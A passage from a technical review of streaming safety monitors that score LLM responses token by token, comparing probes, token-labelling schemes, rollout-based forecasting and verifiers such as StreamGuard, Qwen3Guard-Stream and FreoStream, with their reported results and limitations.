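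Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that a model keeps at each token position. Each layer adds two outputs to it, one from attention and one from an MLP, a small neural network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP transforms the information at the current position. A probe can instead read either output before the model adds it to the total.

He and colleagues found that the choice between MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream could matter more than the choice of training loss. In the chemical tests, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma. In the biological tests, attention outputs worked best on Llama and Gemma, by 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, while MLP outputs worked best on Qwen.

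It is unclear why the residual stream did so much worse. The probe reads all layers at once, so in principle it could subtract one layer's residual stream from the next and recover the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. It couldn't separate the two outputs this way, which may explain part of the gap. Training may also be harder if the useful differences between layers are small compared with the totals. No single choice of activations worked best in every case, so a provider would have to compare them for each model and type of harm. That comparison needs separate data, because picking the best option on the test set would exaggerate its performance.

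### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues also average scores over short windows, though mainly to solve a different problem. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts were about 900,000 tokens long and contained a short harmful request hidden among code repositories.

An attention probe weights every token in the prompt, so the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can together outweigh a short harmful request. If a prompt had 50 harmful tokens and 900,000 ordinary ones, and each harmful token had 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens would still have only about 2% of the total weight. Training on long prompts fixed this, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

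The researchers therefore designed a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. It passes the activations from one middle layer through a small neural network and computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens:

v̄_t = Σ a_j·v_j / Σ a_j, summing over the ten tokens up to t

where v_j is a token's score and a_j its attention weight. The highest v̄_t becomes the score for the prompt. The full probe has ten attention heads, each with its own weights. Text outside a window can't dilute the score inside it, and a new token doesn't change the scores of earlier windows.

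The table compares three probes trained only on short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, scored by maximum over single tokens | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |

In these results, the ordinary attention probe missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues describe it as flagging too many long prompts. The false alarms appear when the maximum over single tokens replaces attention, because one misleading token among 900,000 is then enough to flag a prompt. Training with windows greatly reduced these false alarms. A probe trained that way flagged only 1.85% of long harmless prompts, even when the researchers scored it by single tokens.

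Technical vocabulary still caused false alarms. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a historical breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 14.09% of the same security questions. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted some of these errors when they set thresholds, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as much as one on a security question. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on difficult harmless examples, which would reduce false alarms for security professionals but let more attacks through.

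The probe's error, a weighted average of all error rates, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Passing the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash lowered the error below that of either alone, although the error bars are wide. The work led to probes in Google's deployed Gemini models. But the experiments covered only prompts, so they don't show how the probe would behave on a response that is still being written.

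A probe that works on long code prompts may still fail in other fields. He et al. trained their own version of the rolling-window probe and tested it on their biology conversations. On Llama, its restricted AUROC was 19.58%, compared with 68.29% for SC-TopK.

### Long conversations between experts

He et al. acknowledge that their method still performs worse in professional conversations full of specialist terms. Averaging reduces the effect of an isolated word, but a microbiologist discussing an experiment may use such words in every sentence for thousands of tokens. The scores then stay consistently high, which is the pattern that SC-TopK treats as evidence of harm. Long, multi-turn conversations make this worse because the monitor has to score each stage before the rest of the discussion is available.

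Most of the probes they tested also failed on conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease around the world. The users wanted advice on progressing in the game, and much of the text was about how an infection spreads. Requiring more windows to agree would not help, because many windows really do discuss spreading a disease. The monitor has to keep track of the fact that the conversation is about a game and interpret everything else accordingly. He et al. suggest combining evidence from individual passages with a model of the whole conversation, but leave that to future work.

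## Can token labels be made automatically, and what do they gain?

The methods so far keep one label per exchange and change the loss. Researchers can also have other models mark which parts of each response are harmful, and train the monitor on those marks. This costs far less than human annotation, but the monitor also learns the labeling models' mistakes.

### Marking nouns, verbs and adjectives

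To build a dataset called FineHarm, Li and colleagues first had a language model split each response into sentences and mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then discarded responses labeled harmful that had no harmful sentences, and responses labeled harmless that had any. Finally, they used a part-of-speech tagger to find the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences. They labeled those words "harmful" and all other words "harmless", because they had observed that harmful intent shows more in content words than in words like "of" and "and".

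One prompt in the dataset asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, instructions for breaking into someone's email, and a breakfast recipe, and the response supplies all four. Copying the exchange's label to every token would mark even the poem and the recipe as harmful, while FineHarm's labels mark only the hacking instructions.

FineHarm contains 12,837 harmful responses and 16,245 harmless ones. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words are labeled harmful, and these words are spread fairly evenly throughout the response.

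These labels mark neither whether the text so far is harmful nor whether the response will become harmful. Suppose a harmful sentence begins "Find the victim's email address". "Find" is labeled "harmful", although a monitor at that point hasn't read the rest of the sentence. The next word, "the", is labeled "harmless", even though an earlier sentence may already have made the response harmful. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would alternate between "harmful" and "harmless" depending on each word's grammatical role. *SentGuard* (2026) avoids such unstable scores by checking only completed sentences.

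The labelling model reads the whole response at once, so it may mark a sentence as harmful because of later text that a monitor won't have yet. It is also instructed to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", so it probably marks some harmless ones.

The filter may do more damage. There were 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless responses before filtering. FineHarm lacks 9% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones, presumably because the labelling model marked at least one sentence in each of those harmless responses as harmful. FineHarm has therefore probably lost many of the harmless responses that contain alarming sentences, which help train a monitor not to rely on keywords. The test set is a tenth of the same filtered data, so it lacks them too.

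### A loss with three parts

The Streaming Content Monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm is a Qwen2.5 language model with two output layers. The token scorer gives a score at every token. The response scorer reads only the last token and predicts the label of the whole response. The training loss is

loss = α·L_tok + (1 - α)·L_resp + β·L_logic

L_tok is the binary cross-entropy on the word labels, L_resp is the binary cross-entropy on the exchange's label, and the constants α and β weight the two losses. The researchers use the response scorer only during training, to teach the shared model something about how responses end.

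The logic term expresses the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. If h is the response scorer's probability of harm and m is the highest token probability,

L_logic = -log(1 - h + h·m)

| Response score h | Highest token score m | L_logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The term is large only when the response scorer predicts harm but no token scores high. The researchers also want every token of a harmless response to score low, but the formula doesn't enforce this. When the response score h is 0.1, raising the highest token score m from 0.2 to 0.9 slightly lowers the loss. The term can push the highest token score up but never down, so L_tok alone has to keep the scores of harmless text low.

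Results at two of the three model sizes fit this reading. With 7 billion parameters, adding the logic term raised the share of harmful responses caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 2.3%. The 0.5-billion monitor showed a similar trade-off, while both rates improved at 1.5 billion. A provider worried about false alarms might therefore prefer the 7-billion monitor without the term.

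When Li and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the word labels from training, the monitor raised frequent false alarms. They conclude that it can't rely on response-level information alone. The formula may also explain the false alarms, because with α at 0 the token scorer learns only from the logic term, which never lowers a token's score. The result is therefore weak evidence against exchange-level labels in general.

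### Running a full-response classifier on prefixes

For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers to score complete responses at the end, then applied them to every prefix of a response. Both these classifiers and the monitor flag a response once k of its tokens, not necessarily adjacent, have scored at least θ. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 10 and of θ from 0.5 to 0.9, and kept the best combination for each system.

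Their main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The table shows the results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| System | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-response classifier, complete responses | 92.3% | 6.7% | 92.75 |
| Full-response classifier, growing prefixes | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.60 |
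| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.45 |

On prefixes, the classifier caught more harmful responses than before, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones, so its macro F1 fell by 14 points. The last-token rule has this weakness because training under it never constrains the scores at earlier positions. Macro F1 fell less for smaller classifiers, by 7.0 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 10.4 at 1.5 billion.

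The monitor beat the 7-billion-parameter classifier that read complete responses, but that comparison favors the monitor because this classifier did worse than both smaller ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the full-response classifier scored 98.19 and the monitor 97.91.

On average, the monitor flagged harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, and it flagged about half of them within the first 10%. Li and colleagues did not compare these flags with the point where the harm began, so some flags may have come before any harm. They also found that the monitor mostly stops on verbs and nouns, which they take as a sign that it responds to harmful actions and their objects. But the training labels marked only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so a monitor that detects harm poorly could show the same pattern.

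### Labels, loss or stopping rule?

The researchers also trained 1.5-billion-parameter monitors on other kinds of labels, including copied ones, which allows an estimate of how much of the improvement comes from the word labels. All the systems were tested on the same responses and scored only on their verdict on the whole response, so none had to reproduce the word labels.

| System (1.5 billion parameters) | Macro F1 |
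|---|---|
| Full-response classifier on prefixes | 87.79 |
| Monitor, labels from probability differences | 89.92 |
| Monitor, labels from deleted words | 92.76 |
| Monitor, copied exchange labels | 95.38 |
| Monitor, part-of-speech labels | 97.91 |
| Monitor, part-of-speech labels, no logic term | 92.53 |
| Monitor, part-of-speech labels, no response scorer | 93.79 |

The final monitor beats the classifier on prefixes by 10.1 points. The monitor with copied labels, which need no further annotation, already beats it by 7.6, and the part-of-speech labels add the other 2.5. That added gain may be slightly overstated, because the scores in the comparison of labels match the final test results, which suggests that the researchers chose the labelling method on the test set. On the other hand, the test counts any flag on a harmful response as correct, so it can't show whether copied labels made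 the monitor flag harmless openings.

Finer labels can be worse than copied ones. One of the rejected methods counts a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it assign it very different probabilities. The other has GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response is harmless, then counts the deleted words as harmful. Monitors trained on either kind of label did worse than the monitor trained on copied labels.

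The training loss seems to matter at least as much as the labels. Without the logic term or the response scorer, the monitor scored 4 to 5 points lower, which put it below the monitor trained on copied labels with the full loss.

The stopping rule also has a large effect. As k rose from 1 to 10, the monitor's precision increased from about 84% to 98%, while its recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Since 44% of the responses are harmful, 84% precision means that a monitor that stops at the first high-scoring token (k = 1) would interrupt about 15% of harmless responses. With k = 4, which the researchers chose for all three sizes, the monitors interrupted 2% to 4% of them.

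The prefix classifiers used the same rule, but at the two larger sizes their best settings were θ = 0.9 and k = 10, the strictest the researchers tried. Since the 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98.4% of harmful responses, a stricter threshold might have removed many of its false alarms without letting through too many harmful responses. The 18.85-point gap between this classifier and the monitor is therefore probably larger than the benefit of the new training.

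The monitor did much worse on data from outside FineHarm. On ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 43% of the harmful cases and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Datasets define harm differently, which may explain part of the drop, but a provider could not assume that the 97% result on FineHarm would hold for its own traffic.

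### Finding the onset by sampling continuations

FineHarm's labels don't mark a single point at which a response becomes harmful. The Qwen team looked for that point directly. For each harmful training response, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the following procedure:

1. At each token, several language models continue the response from the prefix that ends there. These continuations are called rollouts.
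2. The team's own full-response classifier judges each completed response. The position passes if at least 85% of them are unsafe.
3. A larger language model, Qwen3-235B, judges each passing prefix as it stands.
4. The first position that passes both tests becomes the onset. All earlier tokens get the label "safe", while the onset and everything after it get the label of the whole response.

The team also uses the label "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context, and searches for its onset in the same way.

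In the pesticide answer, suppose 95% of the rollouts from token 250, just before the instructions begin, are harmful. The position passes the first test, but the judge finds nothing harmful in the text so far. If the judge first flags the text at token 260, where an ingredient appears, that token becomes the onset. A closing paragraph on ventilation would also be labeled "unsafe", which is correct if each label applies to all the text up to that token.

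If the judge were always right, the rollouts would be unnecessary. Every completed response that begins with a harmful prefix is itself harmful, so such a prefix should always pass the 85% test. The rollouts matter when the judge wrongly flags a harmless prefix. Most continuations may then turn out harmless, in which case the prefix fails the test and the judge's error is corrected.

The rollouts take a lot of computation. With eight at each position, a 400-token response would need 3,200 of them. If each one ran until about token 400, the models would have to generate about 640,000 tokens to find where a single response becomes unsafe. The monitor also adopts the full-response classifier's standard for what is unsafe, because that classifier judges all the rollouts.

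The finished monitor flags a response only after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial, to avoid false alarms from single tokens. Its average F1 over seven English response benchmarks was between 79.2 and 81.8 depending on model size, 1.9 to 2.8 points below the team's full-response classifiers. For each benchmark, the team counted "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher score, so all of these averages are somewhat inflated. The gap is much smaller than the 7 to 14 points that Li and colleagues' classifiers lost on prefixes, although the tests differ.

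To measure timing, the team asked human annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The monitor's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. The team had dropped responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the start of the unsafe content was probably clearer than usual in the rest. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of the 569 tested.

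*NExT-Guard*, which tests a rival method that needs no token labels, reports less favourable results on timing. Annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter monitor and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to flag responses before the first marked token. The paper attributes this to a reliance on keywords.

Both results can be true. If a harmful sentence starts at token 251 and its first explicitly harmful word comes at token 265, a flag at token 253 is exact when measured by sentence but 12 tokens early when measured by word.

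The same researchers also compared the two monitors' accuracy on three response benchmarks. The Qwen team's monitor had an average F1 of 75.7 and the Streaming Content Monitor 74.5, with an uncertainty of roughly two points on each benchmark. The monitors also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But it provides no evidence that labels from compute-intensive rollouts produced a more accurate monitor than labels from a part-of-speech tagger.

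### Borrowing onsets from a finished monitor

*Run One, Get Two* avoids new rollouts by using the smallest of the Qwen team's streaming monitors as a teacher. The student is a set of small trainable additions to the upper layers of the model that writes the responses (here Qwen3-0.6B). It shares most of that model's computation, so it adds only 3.5% to the time per token, while running the teacher as a separate monitor adds 86%.

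The researchers pick 128 random positions in each training response. If the response is harmless, they label all of them 0 without using the teacher. If it is harmful, they place the onset where the teacher first flags two tokens in a row, then label the sampled positions before the onset 0 and the others 1. The last token keeps the label of the whole response and counts as much in the loss as the 128 sampled positions together. In the pesticide answer, about 80 of the positions would fall in the safe opening and 48 in the instructions.

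Since the teacher processes only harmful responses, its false alarms on harmless ones can't corrupt the labels. But it finds no onset in 11.6% of the harmful responses. In those, the sampled positions get 0 and the last token gets 1, so the student learns to keep its score low until the last token. These may well be the responses whose harm is hardest to detect.

The researchers set the student's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 1,703 harmless responses, and then tested it on the Qwen team's 813 harmful ones. A student trained only on final tokens detected 19.9% of the harmful responses, while one trained with the 128 sampled positions detected 83.5%. Both had an F1 of about 81.5 on complete responses, so testing only complete responses would not have revealed the difference.

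Training on final tokens probably failed so badly because some harmless responses had stray high scores before the last token. The threshold then had to be very high to keep false alarms at 5%, and most harmful responses never reached it.

Most of the gain in detection doesn't seem to require the teacher's onsets. In a pilot run without them, the student detected 85.0% of the harmful responses, slightly more than with them. But its median flag came 25 tokens after the onset instead of 5, a delay of about 15 more words, which is enough for one step of a recipe.

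The paper doesn't specify what labels the sampled positions had in the pilot. If the researchers copied them from the exchange, the delay is surprising, because copied labels should cause early flags. The limit on false alarms may explain the delay. Copied labels also raise the scores of harmless responses that open like harmful ones, so the threshold has to be higher to stay within the limit, and the student has to process more harmful text before its score reaches that threshold. These figures are less certain than the others because the pilot was a single run.

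With the teacher's onsets, the student's scores rise when the harm begins. Its highest score had a median of 0.002 before the harmful passage and 0.984 after the onset. A monitor that mainly scored the prompt, as one of Lenin and colleagues' monitors apparently did, would not show such a jump.

False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers lowered the limit on false alarms from 5% to 1%, detection fell to 59.5%. The threshold set to flag 5% of harmless responses flagged 8.3% of them in another test, drawn from BeaverTails.

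The additions to the model also improved detection. On complete responses, a probe that read the model's unmodified activations had an F1 of 72.5, while the student scored 81.5 with the same data and final-token labels. Better token labels may therefore help little if the activations a probe reads don't separate harmful text from harmless text well enough.

The test may also have favoured the student, because its teacher and the 813 test responses come from the same team. On those responses, the student's detection rate for harmful responses was 11.8 percentage points higher than that of SingProbe, a probe trained on different labels. SingProbe did better on another benchmark, with an AUROC of 98.6% against the student's 92.8%, but the same language model had produced that benchmark's onset labels and annotated SingProbe's training data. A monitor trained on automatic labels may therefore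 partly learn how the labelling model classifies harm.

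## Can a monitor be trained to forecast where a response is going?

The Qwen team samples continuations of each prefix only to decide whether harm has already begun. *Predict, Don't React*, a paper from the company SB Intuitions, uses the same kind of sampling to train a monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. Its score can therefore rise before anything harmful has appeared.

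### Sixteen continuations for each prefix

StreamGuard's target is the expected harm V_t, the average score a judge would give to complete responses that begin with the prefix. Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so the researchers sample M of them:

v_t = (1/M)·Σ_m O(x_1, ..., x_t, continuation m)

They use M = 16, with four rollouts from each of four models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The judge O is one of the Qwen team's full-response classifiers. At the last token, where nothing remains to predict, the target is the exchange's own label. The loss for an exchange with n supervised positions is

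loss = -(1/n)·Σ_t [v_t·log(p_t) + (1 - v_t)·log(1 - p_t)]

This is binary cross-entropy with fractional labels. At a single position, it is smallest when the monitor's score p_t equals v_t.

If the judge finds 4 of the 16 rollouts harmful, the target is 0.25 with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/16), or about 0.11, so the true value could easily be 0.15 or 0.35. Copying the exchange's label is like using a single rollout, which would give a target of 0 or 1 with a standard error of 0.43.

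The sampling error of 0.11 assumes 16 independent draws from the mixture of models. Drawing exactly four from each model reduces the error if the models behave differently. In the extreme case, one model always continues harmfully and the other three never do, so every batch has exactly 4 harmful continuations out of 16. The target then has no sampling error, but its value of 0.25 is only the share of misbehaving models in the pool.

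Huang and colleagues, who also train on rollouts, measured the sampling error for ten-token prefixes by comparing estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 128 rollouts. The typical error was 0.10 with 8 rollouts, 0.07 with 16 and 0.05 with 32. With 16 rollouts, 3.6% of prefixes fell on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The error is below 0.11 because many prefixes have a risk close to 0 or 1, where samples vary less. Sampling errors also partly cancel out in training because the estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

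The larger problem is the amount of computation needed for training. Supervising every token of a 3,000-token response would take about 48,000 rollouts, or 72 million generated tokens if each ran to the full length. The StreamGuard researchers therefore supervise the first part of a long response densely and the rest more sparsely. Supervising the first 64 tokens and every second one after that would take about 24,500 rollouts for the same response. The finished monitor needs no rollouts, because it produces its score in one step per token. The largest version took 9.5 milliseconds per token, just under the 9.8 that Llama 3 8B took to generate each token.

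The researchers also run fewer rollouts by sampling continuations only for harmful prompts, because in their data every harmful response answers a harmful prompt. This is sensible, but it means the training data contain nothing like the pesticide answer, a harmful response to a harmless question. Presumably every prefix of a response to a harmless prompt gets a target of 0, so the monitor may learn that such responses stay harmless.

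### More detections, though not clearly earlier ones

The main comparison is with the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter streaming monitor in its strict mode. Both monitors flag a response after two consecutive unsafe predictions.

| | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, six response benchmarks | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Harmful responses flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
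| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless responses with alarming words flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The timing figures come from the Qwen team's 813 harmful responses, and a flag is on time if it comes by the end of the sentence where annotators placed the onset. StreamGuard does better almost entirely because it flags responses that the Qwen monitor misses. Among the responses each monitor flagged, 97.4% of StreamGuard's flags were on time, compared with 97.6% of the Qwen monitor's. This test can hardly show the earlier flags that a forecaster ought to produce, because all on-time flags count the same and the onset sentence is usually the first in the response.

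It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from forecasting. The two monitors differ in their underlying models, training data and targets, and the researchers did not train a version of StreamGuard on copied labels or onsets. The 1.5-point lead is over the Qwen team's larger monitor. Their 4-billion-parameter monitor scored higher, at 81.0, so StreamGuard's lead over it is smaller. Lenin and colleagues got an average F1 of 83.6 on the same six benchmarks with a 0.8-billion-parameter monitor trained on labels that change at the onset. Their score is somewhat inflated, because they chose their thresholds on these benchmarks and designed some training data around errors on them, but a monitor evidently doesn't have to forecast to do well on these tests.

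StreamGuard's targets are easy to reuse for monitors with different tokenizers because each target is attached to a piece of text. A label like "the harm starts at token 251" is harder to reuse, since token 251 may fall elsewhere in the text under another tokenizer. The researchers used targets made with Llama 3's tokenizer to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 monitor, which had an average F1 of 81.3 and missed 3.5% of the harmful responses. The Llama monitor of the same size scored 80.2 and missed 5.5%. Lenin and colleagues make the point where harm starts reusable too, by storing it as a character position and converting it to tokens afterwards.

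### What changes when the targets change

The researchers retrained the 8-billion-parameter monitor with different ways of making the targets.

| Targets | Average F1 | On time | Never flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 16 rollouts | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Maximum of 16 | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum of 16 | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
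| Rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Mean, every fourth token | 81.1 | 93.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Mean, every eighth token | 81.9 | 93.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Taking the maximum makes the monitor stop more harmful responses in time, but it also flags more harmless ones. Suppose the judge scores each continuation as either 0 or 1, and each continuation of a prefix has a 5% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of 16 is harmful is 1 - 0.95^16, or 56%, so the average target rises from 0.05 to 0.56. Taking the minimum has the opposite effect. If 95% of continuations are harmful, all 16 will be harmful only 44% of the time, so the average target falls to 0.44, below the flagging threshold of 0.5.

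Supervising fewer positions makes little difference. Supervising every eighth token, which takes about 6,000 rollouts for a 3,000-token response, worked as well as the main schedule. Supervising every fourth token did slightly worse than every eighth, most likely because of random variation. The false-positive rates are also imprecise because the test contains only 368 harmless responses, so an increase from 4.5% to 6.8% is about eight more false alarms.

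### Whose continuations, and whose judgment?

Rollouts show how the rollout models would continue a response, but the provider needs to know how its own model would continue it. In the ablations, the monitor flagged 93.8% of harmful responses on time with Llama rollouts and 85.9% with Qwen rollouts. That eight-point gap is about three times the gap between StreamGuard and the Qwen team's monitor. Mixing rollout models makes the targets less dependent on any one model, but they may still be wrong for a model outside the mixture. If a provider improves its model's safety training, the true risk of many prefixes falls while the monitor's scores stay the same.

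Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by sampling from the models they want to monitor. Their results are the best evidence that a monitor can learn to forecast, because they compared its scores with fresh rollouts. For Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, their monitor's mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the Qwen team's streaming monitor. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.34. Even a perfect forecast would have shown a typical error of about 0.07, because the 16 rollouts it was compared with are only a sample.

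The monitor uses the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which contain more information than the text alone. The extra information made little difference for Qwen3-8B, where a version that used only the chosen tokens had a mean squared error of 0.016. Most of the improvement over existing monitors therefore seems to come from training on rollouts.

The judge's mistakes are harder to remove than sampling error. If a judge detects a share a of harmful continuations and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones, the average target for a prefix with true risk v is

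a·v + b·(1 - v)

More rollouts bring the target closer to this number, not to v. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, which had a = 0.944 and b = 0.058 on a test set. With that judge, a risk of 0.25 becomes a target of 0.28. GPT-5 had a = 0.996 and b = 0.414 on the same responses, which would turn 0.25 into 0.56. Some of GPT-5's apparent errors may reflect a stricter standard than the test set's labellers used. Even so, a monitor trained on such targets would stop responses that the provider meant to allow.

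StreamGuard's targets have a related inconsistency. The judge determines every target except the last, which comes from the dataset. If the two sources conflict on a response, the target can jump from nearly 1 to 0 at the final token, even though the text has barely changed.

### A forecast of the next sixteen tokens

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe with a much shorter horizon. It needs no rollouts, because it learns from the onsets in Li and colleagues' FineHarm data. One linear scorer, the hazard head, learns to predict whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. With o for the onset, its label is

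1 if 0 ≤ o - t ≤ 16, and 0 otherwise

In the pesticide answer, tokens 235 to 251 would get a 1. The harmful text after token 251 would get a 0, because its onset has already passed, so this scorer can't do the job alone. A second scorer, the support head, learns to recognise safe and supportive continuations, with text near or after an onset as its negative examples. The third, the residual head, compares safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. It subtracts a summary of the prompt's activations from the current ones and learns to rank the unsafe response higher. The combined score is

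g_t = hazard - α·support + β·residual

and the probe smooths it with a moving average. The three heads have only 387 trained parameters between them, and the probe adds 2.3% to generation time.

The researchers tested their monitor on dialogue and advice with implicit harm. On the Harmful Advice dataset, its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.822 for the Qwen team's 4-billion-parameter monitor. The forecast contributed little to that result. The hazard head alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Adding the support head raised it to 0.843, and adding the residual head raised it to 0.858. The researchers also measured these scores at the end of each response, when nothing was left to forecast.

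A second experiment did test early flags. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 320 harmful requests with an instruction not to refuse, and set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of safe responses in separate data. The probe flagged 64% of the answers within 64 tokens, while the Qwen team's monitor flagged 11%. But that monitor used its default threshold, and nobody checked whether the answers were harmful. Nearly nine-tenths of the probe's flags came within the first eight tokens, which reveal little about the response, so the probe was probably reacting mostly to the prompt.

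### Should a forecast stop a response?

The argument for stopping on a forecast is strongest when almost every continuation is harmful. A monitor that stops a response only after it has become harmful will always let some harmful text through, and for some subjects the first few words, such as the name of an ingredient, are the valuable part. If the expected harm is 0.95, stopping at once blocks a harmless answer in only about one case in twenty. The provider also doesn't have to decide exactly where harm begins, which annotators disagree about.

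The case for stopping a response based on a forecast is much weaker when the predicted risk is in the middle of the range. StreamGuard uses a threshold of 0.5, so even if its forecasts were perfect, up to half of the responses stopped right at the threshold would have turned out harmless. The user then loses an answer because of text that had not been generated, and that the provider's own model might never have generated.

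Forecasts may also be unreliable for AI agents. Providers especially want to look ahead with agents because their actions can have harmful consequences many steps later, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) questions whether predicted consequences reliably capture the risks.

At a score of 0.5, a provider can hold back the next few tokens until a second monitor has checked them, rather than ignore the forecast or end the response. This delays a harmless answer only briefly. Ending the response because of a forecast seems defensible only for very severe harms or for scores close to 1, and only if the provider has checked those scores against its own model's continuations.

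### Using a forecast to cancel a flag

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions mainly to prevent false alarms. A small streaming monitor scores each token. When it flags one, a verifier built from the same model summarises what will probably come next and reasons about the response as a whole. The system blocks the response only if the verifier also classifies it as harmful. For example, the monitor might flag the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses, and the verifier could cancel the flag because it predicts that the answer will go on to discuss prevention.

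To train the verifier, the researchers collected responses that a larger Qwen monitor had flagged and cut each one off at the point where it was flagged. GPT-4o predicted the continuation from the prefix, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the real continuation so that the researchers could discard poor predictions. GPT-4o was then shown the correct label and wrote the reasoning. That label came from the source of the exchange, so the method doesn't need a human to mark where the harm begins.

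The table shows average results on responses from GPT-4o, over four kinds of attack and four collections of sensitive but harmless requests.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original streaming monitor | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream without the extra monitor training | 17.1% | 7.1% |
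| Full-response classifier of the same size | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The verifier accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals, and it lets through only about half a percentage point more attacks. This doesn't show that predicting the future is what helps, because Wang and colleagues removed the whole verifier and never tested one that reasoned about the prefix without predicting anything. A classifier that read the real ending still refused 17.1% (last row), so the verifier's training may matter more. About 40% of its training examples came from a larger collection in the same family as one of the four test sets.

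The lower attack rate comes from extra training of the first monitor. Wang and colleagues compute one gradient g_s from token labels and another, g_r, from the reasoning data. They keep only the part of g_r that lies along g_s, which is c·g_s for some number c, and add it to g_s. With their settings the update is

g_s + c·g_s = (1 + c)·g_s

This points in the same direction as g_s. If it is computed over all the weights at once, as the formula implies, the reasoning data can change the size of each training step but not its direction. So the improvement probably comes more from extra training on token-labelled attacks, two of which also appear in the test, than from anything the monitor learned about where a response is going.

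Reasoning doesn't reliably improve predictions of harm either. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well monitors anticipate harm, turning on reasoning consistently lowered language models' scores. Humans averaged 0.907 on its main measure, compared with 0.839 for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. These models weren't specifically trained for the task, which may explain why FreoStream's verifier did better.

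FreoStream's verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and the response continues in the meantime. Wang and colleagues report little added delay overall, but they did not measure how much harmful text a user could read before the verifier finished.

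## Can the model's internal states reveal when harm begins without token labels?

The token labels described so far come from a judge, a teacher model or sampled continuations. Kelp, NExT-Guard and ShieldHead start from labels on whole texts and look for the onset of harm in a model's activations. Whole-text labels don't determine where the onset is, so Kelp also makes an assumption about the order of harmless and harmful text. NExT-Guard uses a way of describing activations that was learned without safety labels, and ShieldHead lets the monitor revise its own token labels during training.

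### A score that remembers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a small network to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Unlike a linear probe, Kelp keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every token and that starts from a summary of the prompt. At each token it uses the new activations and the old state to compute a proposal ŝ_t, then mixes the two:

s_t = (1 - u_t)·s_(t-1) + u_t·ŝ_t

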